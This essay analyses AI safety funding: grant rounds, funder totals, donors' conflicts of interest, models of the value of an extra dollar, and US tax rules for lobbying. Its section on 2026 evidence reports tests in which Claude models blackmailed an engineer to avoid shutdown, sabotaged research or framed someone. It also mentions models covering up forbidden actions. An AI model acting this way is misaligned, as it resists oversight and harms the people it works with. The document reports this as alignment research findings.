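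This is sensible if the other donors do pay. In September 2026 Coefficient announced a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety group. That averages over $35 million a year, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all 88 of its recipients in 2025. If a fund gives only a small share of its money to technical research, its recommenders may simply have expected other donors to cover it.

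The simulated average recommender gave 31% of its money to the clearly technical groups, compared with 7% from the six main recommenders, 9% from the freedom group and 11% from the fairness group. Most of the difference comes from one grant, $676,000 to FAR AI. Without it, the average recommender's figure falls to about 12%, so the difference is weak evidence that the panel as a whole valued technical research more than its members' individual choices suggest.

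FAR AI also benefited from a new rule that let applicants ask for some of their money as a matching pledge, which the donor pays only if other people give too. FAR AI accepted a match of 25 cents for each outside dollar on a pledge of $719,000.

Outside donations needed = $719,000 ÷ 0.25 = $2,876,000

The software counted that outside money as part of the grant's benefit, which raised the applicant's score. The rule therefore favours groups that already have other donors, as many technical groups do. Pledges made up 40% of the clearly technical money, compared with 26% of the whole round. If nobody had met the conditions, the lower bound would have been 8% instead of 10%.

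Two of the panel's six main recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, help to run MIRI. Recommenders cannot direct money to groups they have a conflict of interest with, and the main recommenders together directed only $46,000 of MIRI's grant. The three freedom recommenders directed the other $1,561,000. The rule worked, but the outcome shows that two or three enthusiastic recommenders can provide most of what a charity raises in a year.

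### A donor's comparison by papers and budgets

The recommenders have little time for each application, and most funders publish little about how they rank charities. *GiveWell for AI Safety* notes that Open Philanthropy and Longview had published only their criteria, while two individuals had reviewed the field organisation by organisation. They were Mowshowitz and Larks, a pseudonymous donor who posted a long comparison every December from 2016 to 2021.

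Larks read and summarised the papers that each organisation had produced that year, then compared how much each one spent, how much it held in reserve, and how long the reserve would last. The last figure matters because a charity with years of money in hand, as MIRI had in 2021, can do excellent work and still have little use for another donation.

The method suited a field small enough for one person to read most of the papers. It could not assess MIRI's private research, and it undervalued policy groups whose best work happens in private conversations. It also depended on one reader's judgement of quality, since five minor papers may be worth less than one good one. By 2021 the number of papers had made the task enormous, and no one has kept up an equally thorough annual review since.

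University institutes looked good in such a comparison because their staff have to publish. The best known was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. It worked on philosophy, forecasting, governance and some technical research, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended granting it up to about £13.4 million. Despite this funding, the institute closed in April 2024. It said that the Oxford faculty it belonged to had not let it hire or raise funds since 2020.

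Donors now often support people who left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, got $756,000 in the 2025 round, and a small organisation that supports the work of Nick Bostrom, the institute's founder, got $60,000. Four grants to university groups, including the Cornell and Toronto laboratories, totalled $723,000, or 2% of the round.

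### How much donors give to AI safety in total

Manifund's bulletin has the most recent estimate for the whole field. It gives a figure for each large funder, drawn from grant databases, job advertisements, websites and private messages, and describes many of these figures as best guesses. The next table adds them up.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
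| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million | Plan for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Estimate from its announcements |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target on a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit, including other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | Job advertisement |
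| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Published recommendations |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Mixed |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million | |

The 2025 total is fairly reliable, since about 70% of it comes from Coefficient's public database. But $85 million of Coefficient's share belongs to a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and excluding it lowers the total to $481 million. The database also omits some large grants, so the total could be too high or too low.

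The 2026 total is much less reliable, because it consists mostly of plans. It also counts some money twice, for instance when one funder gives through another. The estimate for Longview shows how much can depend on the method. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimated $354 million for 2026 by doubling the half-year rise in a running total on Longview's website, from $89 million to $266 million. The November edition instead uses a $200 million target from Longview's hiring page, which lowers the estimate by more than $150 million without any change in what Longview gave.

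Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much of the total goes to technical research. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building together, but it doesn't give a figure for each. If only a tenth of that went to technical research, it would still be ten times the $3.5 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund clearly gave to it. The field's overall technical share therefore depends almost entirely on how Coefficient divided its money.

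Technical work now seems to make up most of the field. *A genealogy of AI safety* traced the field's research directions through recorded events and found that technical safety had risen to about 60% of those events by 2024–2026, while foundations and strategy had fallen from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6%. But AI companies produce and fund much of the technical research themselves, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to what charities fund.

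### New money for technical research

Some donors now offer large sums specifically for technical work. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited technical proposals and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, ran three calls for proposals in 2026, on trustworthy AI, interpretability, and safety when many AI agents interact. Google DeepMind and others joined the last call, which offered up to $10 million in grants of up to $1 million each. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

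In September 2026 Coefficient began looking for people to start new safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The largest sum would be six times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire 2025 round.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments from five main funders, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $919,000 was about 3% of the total. FAR AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, add a technical governance team, offer fellowships to at least 20 people a year and run more workshops. Even a technical charity, then, spends a good part of its new money on other work, so counting all of FAR AI's grant as technical research slightly overstates the funding for that research.

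Much more may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as Fortune reported in October 2026 when the company filed to go public. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year across all causes. Chuzeville then models how much of the wealth people can sell, how fast they will give it away and what share they will give to AI safety.

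The last of these is anyone's guess, but even a small share would be a great deal of money:

2% of $37 billion = $740 million a year

That is more than all the funders in the table gave in 2025. The founders of the Transformative AI Fund are preparing for it. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the field has too few organisations to use the money they expect.

### The conflict of interest

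A donor whose wealth is in AI shares has a financial interest in which safety work succeeds. Suppose someone has pledged $1 billion of shares in an AI company to charity, and a successful campaign for strict licensing of AI models would lower the share price by 20%. The donor would then have $200 million less to give. Research that made the company's models more reliable could instead raise the price. Even an entirely unselfish donor would have the same incentive, because the loss would fall on the charities. New donors of this kind may therefore favour technical research for the bad reason that it threatens the companies least.

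The recipients also face a conflict of interest. A group that tests AI models may hesitate to publish a result that damages a developer if the developer's employees pay half the group's budget. Even without a threat, the group's managers would know they might lose the money.

On the other hand, employees of AI companies know the technology well, and Mowshowitz thinks they are especially well placed to judge technical proposals. A fund that refused their money would lose that knowledge.

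The conflict dates back to at least 2021, when Anthropic announced its first large investment round. It named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic among the others. The grantmakers that these four investors fund or run supplied about 85% of the $566 million in 2025. Some of the four may have sold or given away their Anthropic shares since 2021.

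Tallinn's record suggests that such donors can act against their financial interest. His stated priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches. The largest part of his 2025 round went to policy and advocacy, including $1.6 million for MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. But one donor's record is limited evidence of how the hundreds of employees who may soon have money to give will use it.

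Funders have tried different safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient, which also invests in AI and biosecurity companies, said in October 2026 that by default it gives the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no stake in firms its policy grants might affect. This arrangement does not cover shares that Coefficient's donors hold personally.

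A donor's simplest remedy is to sell the shares early and give the cash to a fund that someone else controls. Anthropic's founders could do this, but the company's share structure would also let them give away most of their equity and keep a majority of the votes on most matters. Any charity that kept the donated shares would then depend on the success of a company its donors still ran.

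## Whether an extra donation does more in technical research

Technical safety research may have been worth far more than it cost, but the next donation might still do more good elsewhere. The average value of a field is its total benefit divided by what donors have spent on it. The marginal value is the benefit one more dollar adds, which depends on the projects that still lack money. Several large funders plan to give much more to technical research, so the average could be a poor guide to what another donation would do.

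### A model of the next dollar

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that the benefit from a research field tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources put into it, because some problems are far harder than others. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $10,000 each to solve, ten that cost $100,000 and ten that cost $1 million, and the hard problems are worth no more on average than the easy ones. If researchers start with the cheapest, the first ten solutions cost $100,000 in total, the next ten $1 million and the last ten $10 million, so each group costs donors ten times as much as the one before for the same benefit.

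Let F be the field's existing funding and k a measure of how productive the work is.

Benefit = k × log F

Value of an extra dollar = k ÷ F

If technical research has four times the funding of advocacy, its k must also be four times as large for an extra dollar to do equal good in both. The next table shows a case where its k is slightly less than four times as large. The units of benefit are arbitrary, and the averages count from each field's first $1 million.

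| Invented figures | Technical research | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Existing funding (F) | $400 million | $100 million |
| Productivity (k) | 3,500 | 1,000 |
| Average benefit per $1 million so far | 52 | 46 |
| Benefit of the next $1 million | 8.7 | 10.0 |

Technical research has achieved more per dollar on average than the other field, but an extra donation would achieve less there. The average includes the easy problems that researchers solved early, and the next $1 million would have to go to harder ones.

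The logarithmic model fits real fields only roughly. US regulators have approved new drugs at a fairly steady rate while research spending grew exponentially, as the model predicts, though Cotton-Barratt notes that there may be other causes. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of leading contributors grew logarithmically in mature fields but with the square root of the total in new ones. If benefit grows with the square root of funding, an extra dollar adds k ÷ (2√F) of benefit, and a field with four times the funding has to be only twice as productive for an extra dollar to do as much good there. Because AI safety is a young field, the square root may be the better assumption.

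The actual funding ratio is also uncertain. In *AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps*, a report commissioned by the research group Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens (2025) quickly estimated the funding for work that turns safety ideas into law or company practice, such as drafting bills and briefing legislators. He put it at less than a tenth of the funding for technical and policy research combined. On the logarithmic model, research would have to be more than ten times as productive for an extra donation to do as much there, compared with just over three times on the square-root model.

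### Thresholds and lumpy projects

Both curves are smooth, but projects often need a minimum sum. Suppose a laboratory needs $300,000 for an experiment and has raised $250,000. The remaining $50,000 makes the experiment possible, so it is worth much more than the model implies, while another $50,000 after that may be worth almost nothing.

A funding threshold matters mainly to donors who know how much more money a project needs. Someone who gives $10,000 toward a $300,000 experiment, without knowing how much the laboratory has raised, has about a 1 in 30 chance of completing the budget. The expected benefit is one thirtieth of the experiment, the same as if progress rose steadily with funding.

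Cotton-Barratt's companion essay on the theory behind the law excludes fields where one discovery is much more valuable than all the others. AI alignment could be such a field. If safety depends on a single breakthrough, years of funding may have little visible benefit, and the value of a gift depends on how likely it is to bring the breakthrough forward. Cotton-Barratt also warns that returns may be higher than logarithmic at the start of a field and lower near its end.

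It is also hard to decide what counts as one field. Technical research as a whole has plenty of money, but a neglected branch of it may not. Dickens accepts this, but says he is poorly placed to find the neglected branches and that many grantmakers are already looking for them. The model is therefore a stronger argument against giving to technical research indiscriminately than against giving to a particular group that a well-informed donor believes others have missed.

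Mowshowitz objects to judging charities only by what an extra dollar would achieve. If donors help only when an important project is about to fail, charities have an incentive to put their best projects at risk, and those that budget carefully lose out. He recommends also rewarding people for good past work. This is sensible advice for someone who gives every year, but it applies equally to research and advocacy, so it doesn't help a donor choose between them.

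### Research that AI companies already pay for

One reason Dickens gives for funding advocacy is that AI companies invest a significant amount in safety research, while most of their policy spending opposes safety regulation. If donors give $100 million to some line of research and companies spend $300 million on the same problems, total funding F is $400 million, and a donated dollar is worth a quarter of what it would be if the donors were the only funders. No reliable total for company safety spending is readily available, so the size of this effect is unknown.

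The usual reply is that outside research is independent. A company that tests its own model has a commercial reason to release it on time and can choose which results to publish. Mowshowitz calls METR the "gold standard" for outside evaluations of new models. METR received major funding in 2024 or 2025 and then had to fundraise again. He thinks the companies would ideally pay for all of METR's work, but METR would then depend on the companies it tests. Donors with no stake in those companies can fund the work without creating that dependence.

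Outside groups can also study what companies have stopped studying. The Google DeepMind interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks to problems where it could measure practical progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). According to Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026), Anthropic's team also used to concentrate on fully understanding how models work, and now gives more attention to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

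Two of the best-equipped teams in the world have thus left room for others in the long-term research. A donor should ask why before funding it. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, and some have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, so the company needs people to investigate now. Those reasons don't make the long-term work less valuable. But if a team stopped because the work was not producing much, k would be low as well as F, and an extra donation would not do unusually much good.

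Outside groups that rely on wealth from AI shares lose some of their independence. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this conflict of interest in Anthropic's case. If that is right, a donor without AI shares adds most by funding work that could embarrass a developer, which might as easily be a critical evaluation as a campaign.

### Whether safety research speeds up AI development

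Safety research can make AI systems more capable or easier to sell. For example, safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, which helped make chatbots useful enough for a mass market. A donation to technical research could therefore speed up the development of dangerous systems.

Two commenters on *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a discussion thread, disagreed about how much this matters. One put spending at $100 million on safety and $200 billion on AI capabilities, and argued that equal extra effort on both would speed up safety more. The logarithmic model supports this, because another $100 million would double the safety budget but raise the capabilities budget by only 0.05%. The safety figure is too low, since large funders alone gave several times as much in 2025, but capabilities spending is still far larger.

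The other commenter replied that alignment is a much harder problem, and that most people working on it have no convincing plan to stop their insights from helping capabilities research. This objection is fair, because the arithmetic assumes that a dollar of spillover advances capabilities no more than a dollar a company spends on them directly. But one important idea from a small laboratory could be worth far more than it cost.

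The risk varies with the kind of research. A new way to train models to follow instructions will probably make them better products. A test that finds a dangerous ability, or a monitor that catches a model lying, is less help to a developer building the next model. So a donor worried about spillover has reason to prefer testing and monitoring to new training methods, but little reason to avoid technical research.

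### People or money

Extra money achieves little if a field has run out of capable people to hire. A grant may then only raise salaries, or pay a weaker researcher to do work that a better one would have done well. The shortage would be greatest where funders have recently increased their giving most, which is another argument against donating to technical research.

Mowshowitz's experience reviewing applications suggests the opposite. In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support, many of them trying to double their staff. He thought the alignment projects generally looked more promising than before and several could use large donations. The groups' plans to grow suggest that money still limited some of the better ones, though a group that wants to double its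 staff may not be able to do so without lowering its standards.

The evidence on advocacy is thinner. A commenter on *stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had five or six years' experience of lobbying in Britain and reported finding only one or two suitable jobs in up to a year of looking. Another commenter suspected that the movement lacked excellent policy people and was reluctant to fund work that needed them. Both could be right, because groups that offer few jobs don't find out who would apply. Dickens cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates.

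Some donors avoid the question by funding people they know. Mowshowitz recommends unconditional grants to individuals with good judgement, because applying for money takes their time and pushes them towards projects that are easy to explain. *My 2025 donations so far* reports a gift of $50,000 to the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, largely because the donor respected the thinking of its leader, Jan Kulveit, and another of $20,000 to help with conferences on the mathematical theory of AI agents.

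Funding researchers the donor knows personally has a clear advantage on the margin. Mowshowitz points out that other people have probably already funded the obviously good projects, so a project that looks obviously good but still needs money may have a flaw they noticed. When the donor knows the researcher, the project may instead lack money because the large funders have never heard of the researcher. However, donors tend to overrate their friends.

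### Policy work and the limits on lobbying

MIRI's argument that research will finish too late is one reason to fund policy work first. Another is that companies may ignore costly safety methods unless a law requires them, an argument that *stop donating to AI safety research* relies on. A campaigner for PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, goes further in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* and expects meaningful technical safety work only after such a halt.

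Safety methods help only to the extent that they work and developers use them. If the available methods halve the risk from any system they are applied to, and developers responsible for a fifth of the total risk use them, the total risk falls by a tenth.

Risk removed = 50% × 20% = 10%

If safety methods remove 50% of the risk from developers who use them, and 20% of developers do, they remove 10% of the total risk. A law that raised use to 30% would increase that to 15%, while improving the methods to remove 60% would increase it only to 12%. But if the methods removed 10% of the risk and 80% of developers already used them, improving the methods by ten points would double the total risk removed from 8% to 16%, while raising use by ten points would increase it only to 9%. The case for policy first therefore depends on whether good methods are going unused.

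Good methods for aligning models much more capable than today's may not exist yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. A law that requires developers to use existing methods wouldn't address that worry, but one that slows development might, as long as somebody uses the extra time for research.

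The politics have also moved in advocates' favour. Dickens wrote in 2025 that Congress might well become friendlier to regulation after the 2026 elections. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and that month the news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

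US tax law makes lobbying harder to fund than research. Most charities in this field are 501(c)(3) organisations, which can receive tax-deductible gifts but may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit as long as its main purpose is social welfare, but its donors get no deduction. Most private foundations and donor-advised funds can't easily support such groups, so *stop donating to AI safety research* urges individuals to fund them instead.

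In the post's example of the tax cost, a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3). From 2026, the federal deduction excludes giving up to 0.5% of income, so the donor can't deduct the first $25,000.

Tax saved = ($1,000,000 − $25,000) × 35% = $341,250

Cost to the donor = $1,000,000 − $341,250 = $658,750

For the same personal cost, the donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4). Each of those dollars would have to do about 1.5 times as much good to match the deductible gift. That would matter little if lobbying were many times more effective than research. For someone with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000, the two kinds of gift cost the same, because the 0.5% floor means none of the gift is deductible. Gifts of shares follow different rules, so the example doesn't fit many employees of AI companies.

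The limits on a 501(c)(3) also cover less than they seem to. It can freely publish books about extinction, brief officials on the risks, and organise protests. One commenter noted that MIRI and PauseAI US are both 501(c)(3) organisations, and thought the distinction between research and advocacy mattered more to a donor than tax category.

The post overstates how neglected lobbying is. It compares the $310,000 that one group, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, spent on lobbying in 2025 with more than $100 million from the entire AI industry. Anthropic has since given $20 million to a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action, but barred it from using the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The post also counts only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving's main AI fund listed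 for 2025, and a commenter named five more.

A large opposing budget may even reduce what a donation achieves. Suppose the chance of passing a bill equals the safety side's share of all lobbying money. If safety groups spend $5 million and their opponents spend $105 million, another $1 million for safety raises the chance from 4.5% to 5.4%. If the opponents spent only $20 million, it would raise the chance from 20% to 23%, more than three times the gain. Real lobbying doesn't follow such a simple formula, and public opinion can beat money. But the industry's spending doesn't by itself show that a safety donation would have a large effect.

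### Evidence from 2026 on whether the research works

Technical research deserves a high k only if it can find methods that work outside the laboratory. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reported results from Anthropic on a fault in its Claude models. In tests using fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime.

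The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations much like the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%.

They then trained the model on examples in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and asked the AI for advice, and the AI itself was never tempted. This training matched the 1% result with 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 85 million, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on situations like the tests had improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits.

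Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Combined with stories about AIs behaving admirably, they cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was written to match the tests. Anthropic uses these methods to train its newer models.

This is good evidence that alignment research can produce cheap methods whose effects carry over to new situations, but it is less encouraging about how often that happens. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts come from Anthropic, and they are consistent. Kutasov and colleagues tried many kinds of training that did not carry over before finding a few that did, and even those left some misbehaviour.

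For a donor, poor generalisation means that an average alignment project probably achieves less than its test scores suggest. More research could help predict which training will carry over, which nobody can yet do reliably. The 2026 results justify a moderately high k for finding and fixing faults in current models. They are much weaker evidence about systems that can recognise a test and behave well only during it.

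Anthropic paid for this work itself, which strengthens the argument that donors should leave training commercial models to the companies that sell them, and should instead pay outsiders to check whether the training worked.

### AI research assistants and the timing of gifts

AI systems now do part of the research, which may change what a grant should pay for. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test chose the experiments and a separate coding agent ran them. The best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about 30 times as much per attempt.

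If AI makes designing experiments that cheap, computing will make up most of the remaining cost. Suppose a project needs $30,000 of an expert's time and $10,000 of computing. If an AI did the expert's work for $1,000, computing would rise from 25% of the cost to 91%. A grant of computing could then be more useful to a small laboratory than another salary.

There is also direct evidence for safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents a human's idea to start from didn't improve their results.

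Public benchmarks measured all ten faults, so an agent could tell whether it was making progress. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is otherwise "enormously challenging". AI models are still weaker at deciding what to study. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experienced researchers' preferred answer 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing.

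Donated computing power is useful to a group that already has a clear question and a way to measure the answer, but it can't replace people who choose good questions. The need for such people may become a serious weakness for safety research, because much capabilities research has easily measured goals and will gain more from AI research assistants.

The pace of progress may also affect whether it is better to save the money and give later. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a dollar of computing would go 16 times as far after a year. Measured by the quality of the final results, however, each doubling took 14.6 months, so a dollar would go only about 1.8 times as far.

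Even the larger figure is a weak reason to wait, because every other funder's money will achieve more too. Suppose assistants multiply the effect of all spending by m.

Benefit = k × log(m × F) = k × log m + k × log F

The assistants increase the total benefit, but an extra dollar is still worth k ÷ F. Other people will use the better assistants to solve the easier problems, so the donor who waited must pay for harder ones. Waiting helps only if the assistants let researchers work on valuable problems that nobody could work on before, or if other funders are slow to use the assistants.

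A growing F is a reason to give sooner. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity group SecureBio argued in December 2025 that if a lot of money will reach a cause next year, an individual's dollars are worth more now. If large funders follow their plans, field-wide giving will more than triple between 2025 and 2026. If technical research got its share of that increase, an extra dollar would be worth less than a third as much in 2026 as in 2025. Some of those plans will slip, and new charities will find uses for part of the money, but the value of an extra dollar will clearly still fall. A small donation therefore does more good if it funds a researcher who can start this year and has no other funding than if the donor saves it to give later.

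### What individual donors decided

Dickens explained his donations in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*. He puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50% and wants a global ban on developing superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He doesn't expect a ban to succeed, but he also doubts that moderate regulation or alignment research will prevent extinction, and he considers advocacy "less bad than anything else I've heard".

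His favourite charities included MIRI, Palisade Research and PauseAI US, which had received most of his donations the year before. He had since reviewed studies of protests and become fairly confident that peaceful ones help, though the best evidence came from nationwide protests much larger than PauseAI's. He also valued its campaigns to get people to write to Congress, which he thought no other group was running. Most of his charitable money was in a donor-advised fund, so it could not go to political groups.

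He gives no strong argument for ranking advocacy above research, which is the weak point in his reasoning. He acknowledges this, writing, "It just seems true to me." Neglect raises the value of a gift to advocacy only if advocacy has a reasonable chance of working, and he thinks every plan will probably fail. If he is right about the size of the funding gap, his choice still makes sense, because advocacy could be several times less productive than research and still be the better use of his money.

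Mowshowitz is more favourable to research. In his guide for donors, he expressed high confidence in METR, the interpretability group Timaeus and the Alignment Research Center, which works on alignment theory. He also supports mathematical work on how AI agents should reason. He doesn't expect it to make enough progress to matter, but thinks it is worth a try because so few people work on it. His first choice overall was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the Less Wrong website and a conference venue in Berkeley, and would count here as movement-building rather than research or lobbying. He disclosed that he has long-standing ties to its staff and sits on the board of its former parent charity.

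Some technical researchers give their own money to politics. Transformer reported that six people had given directly to pro-AI-safety political action committees (PACs), which raise money to influence elections. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Peter Lofgren, another researcher there. Their employer already pays for technical work, so they may think a personal donation adds more in politics. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on such gifts, estimates that they do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) nonprofits, but he has not published evidence that would let other donors check that figure.
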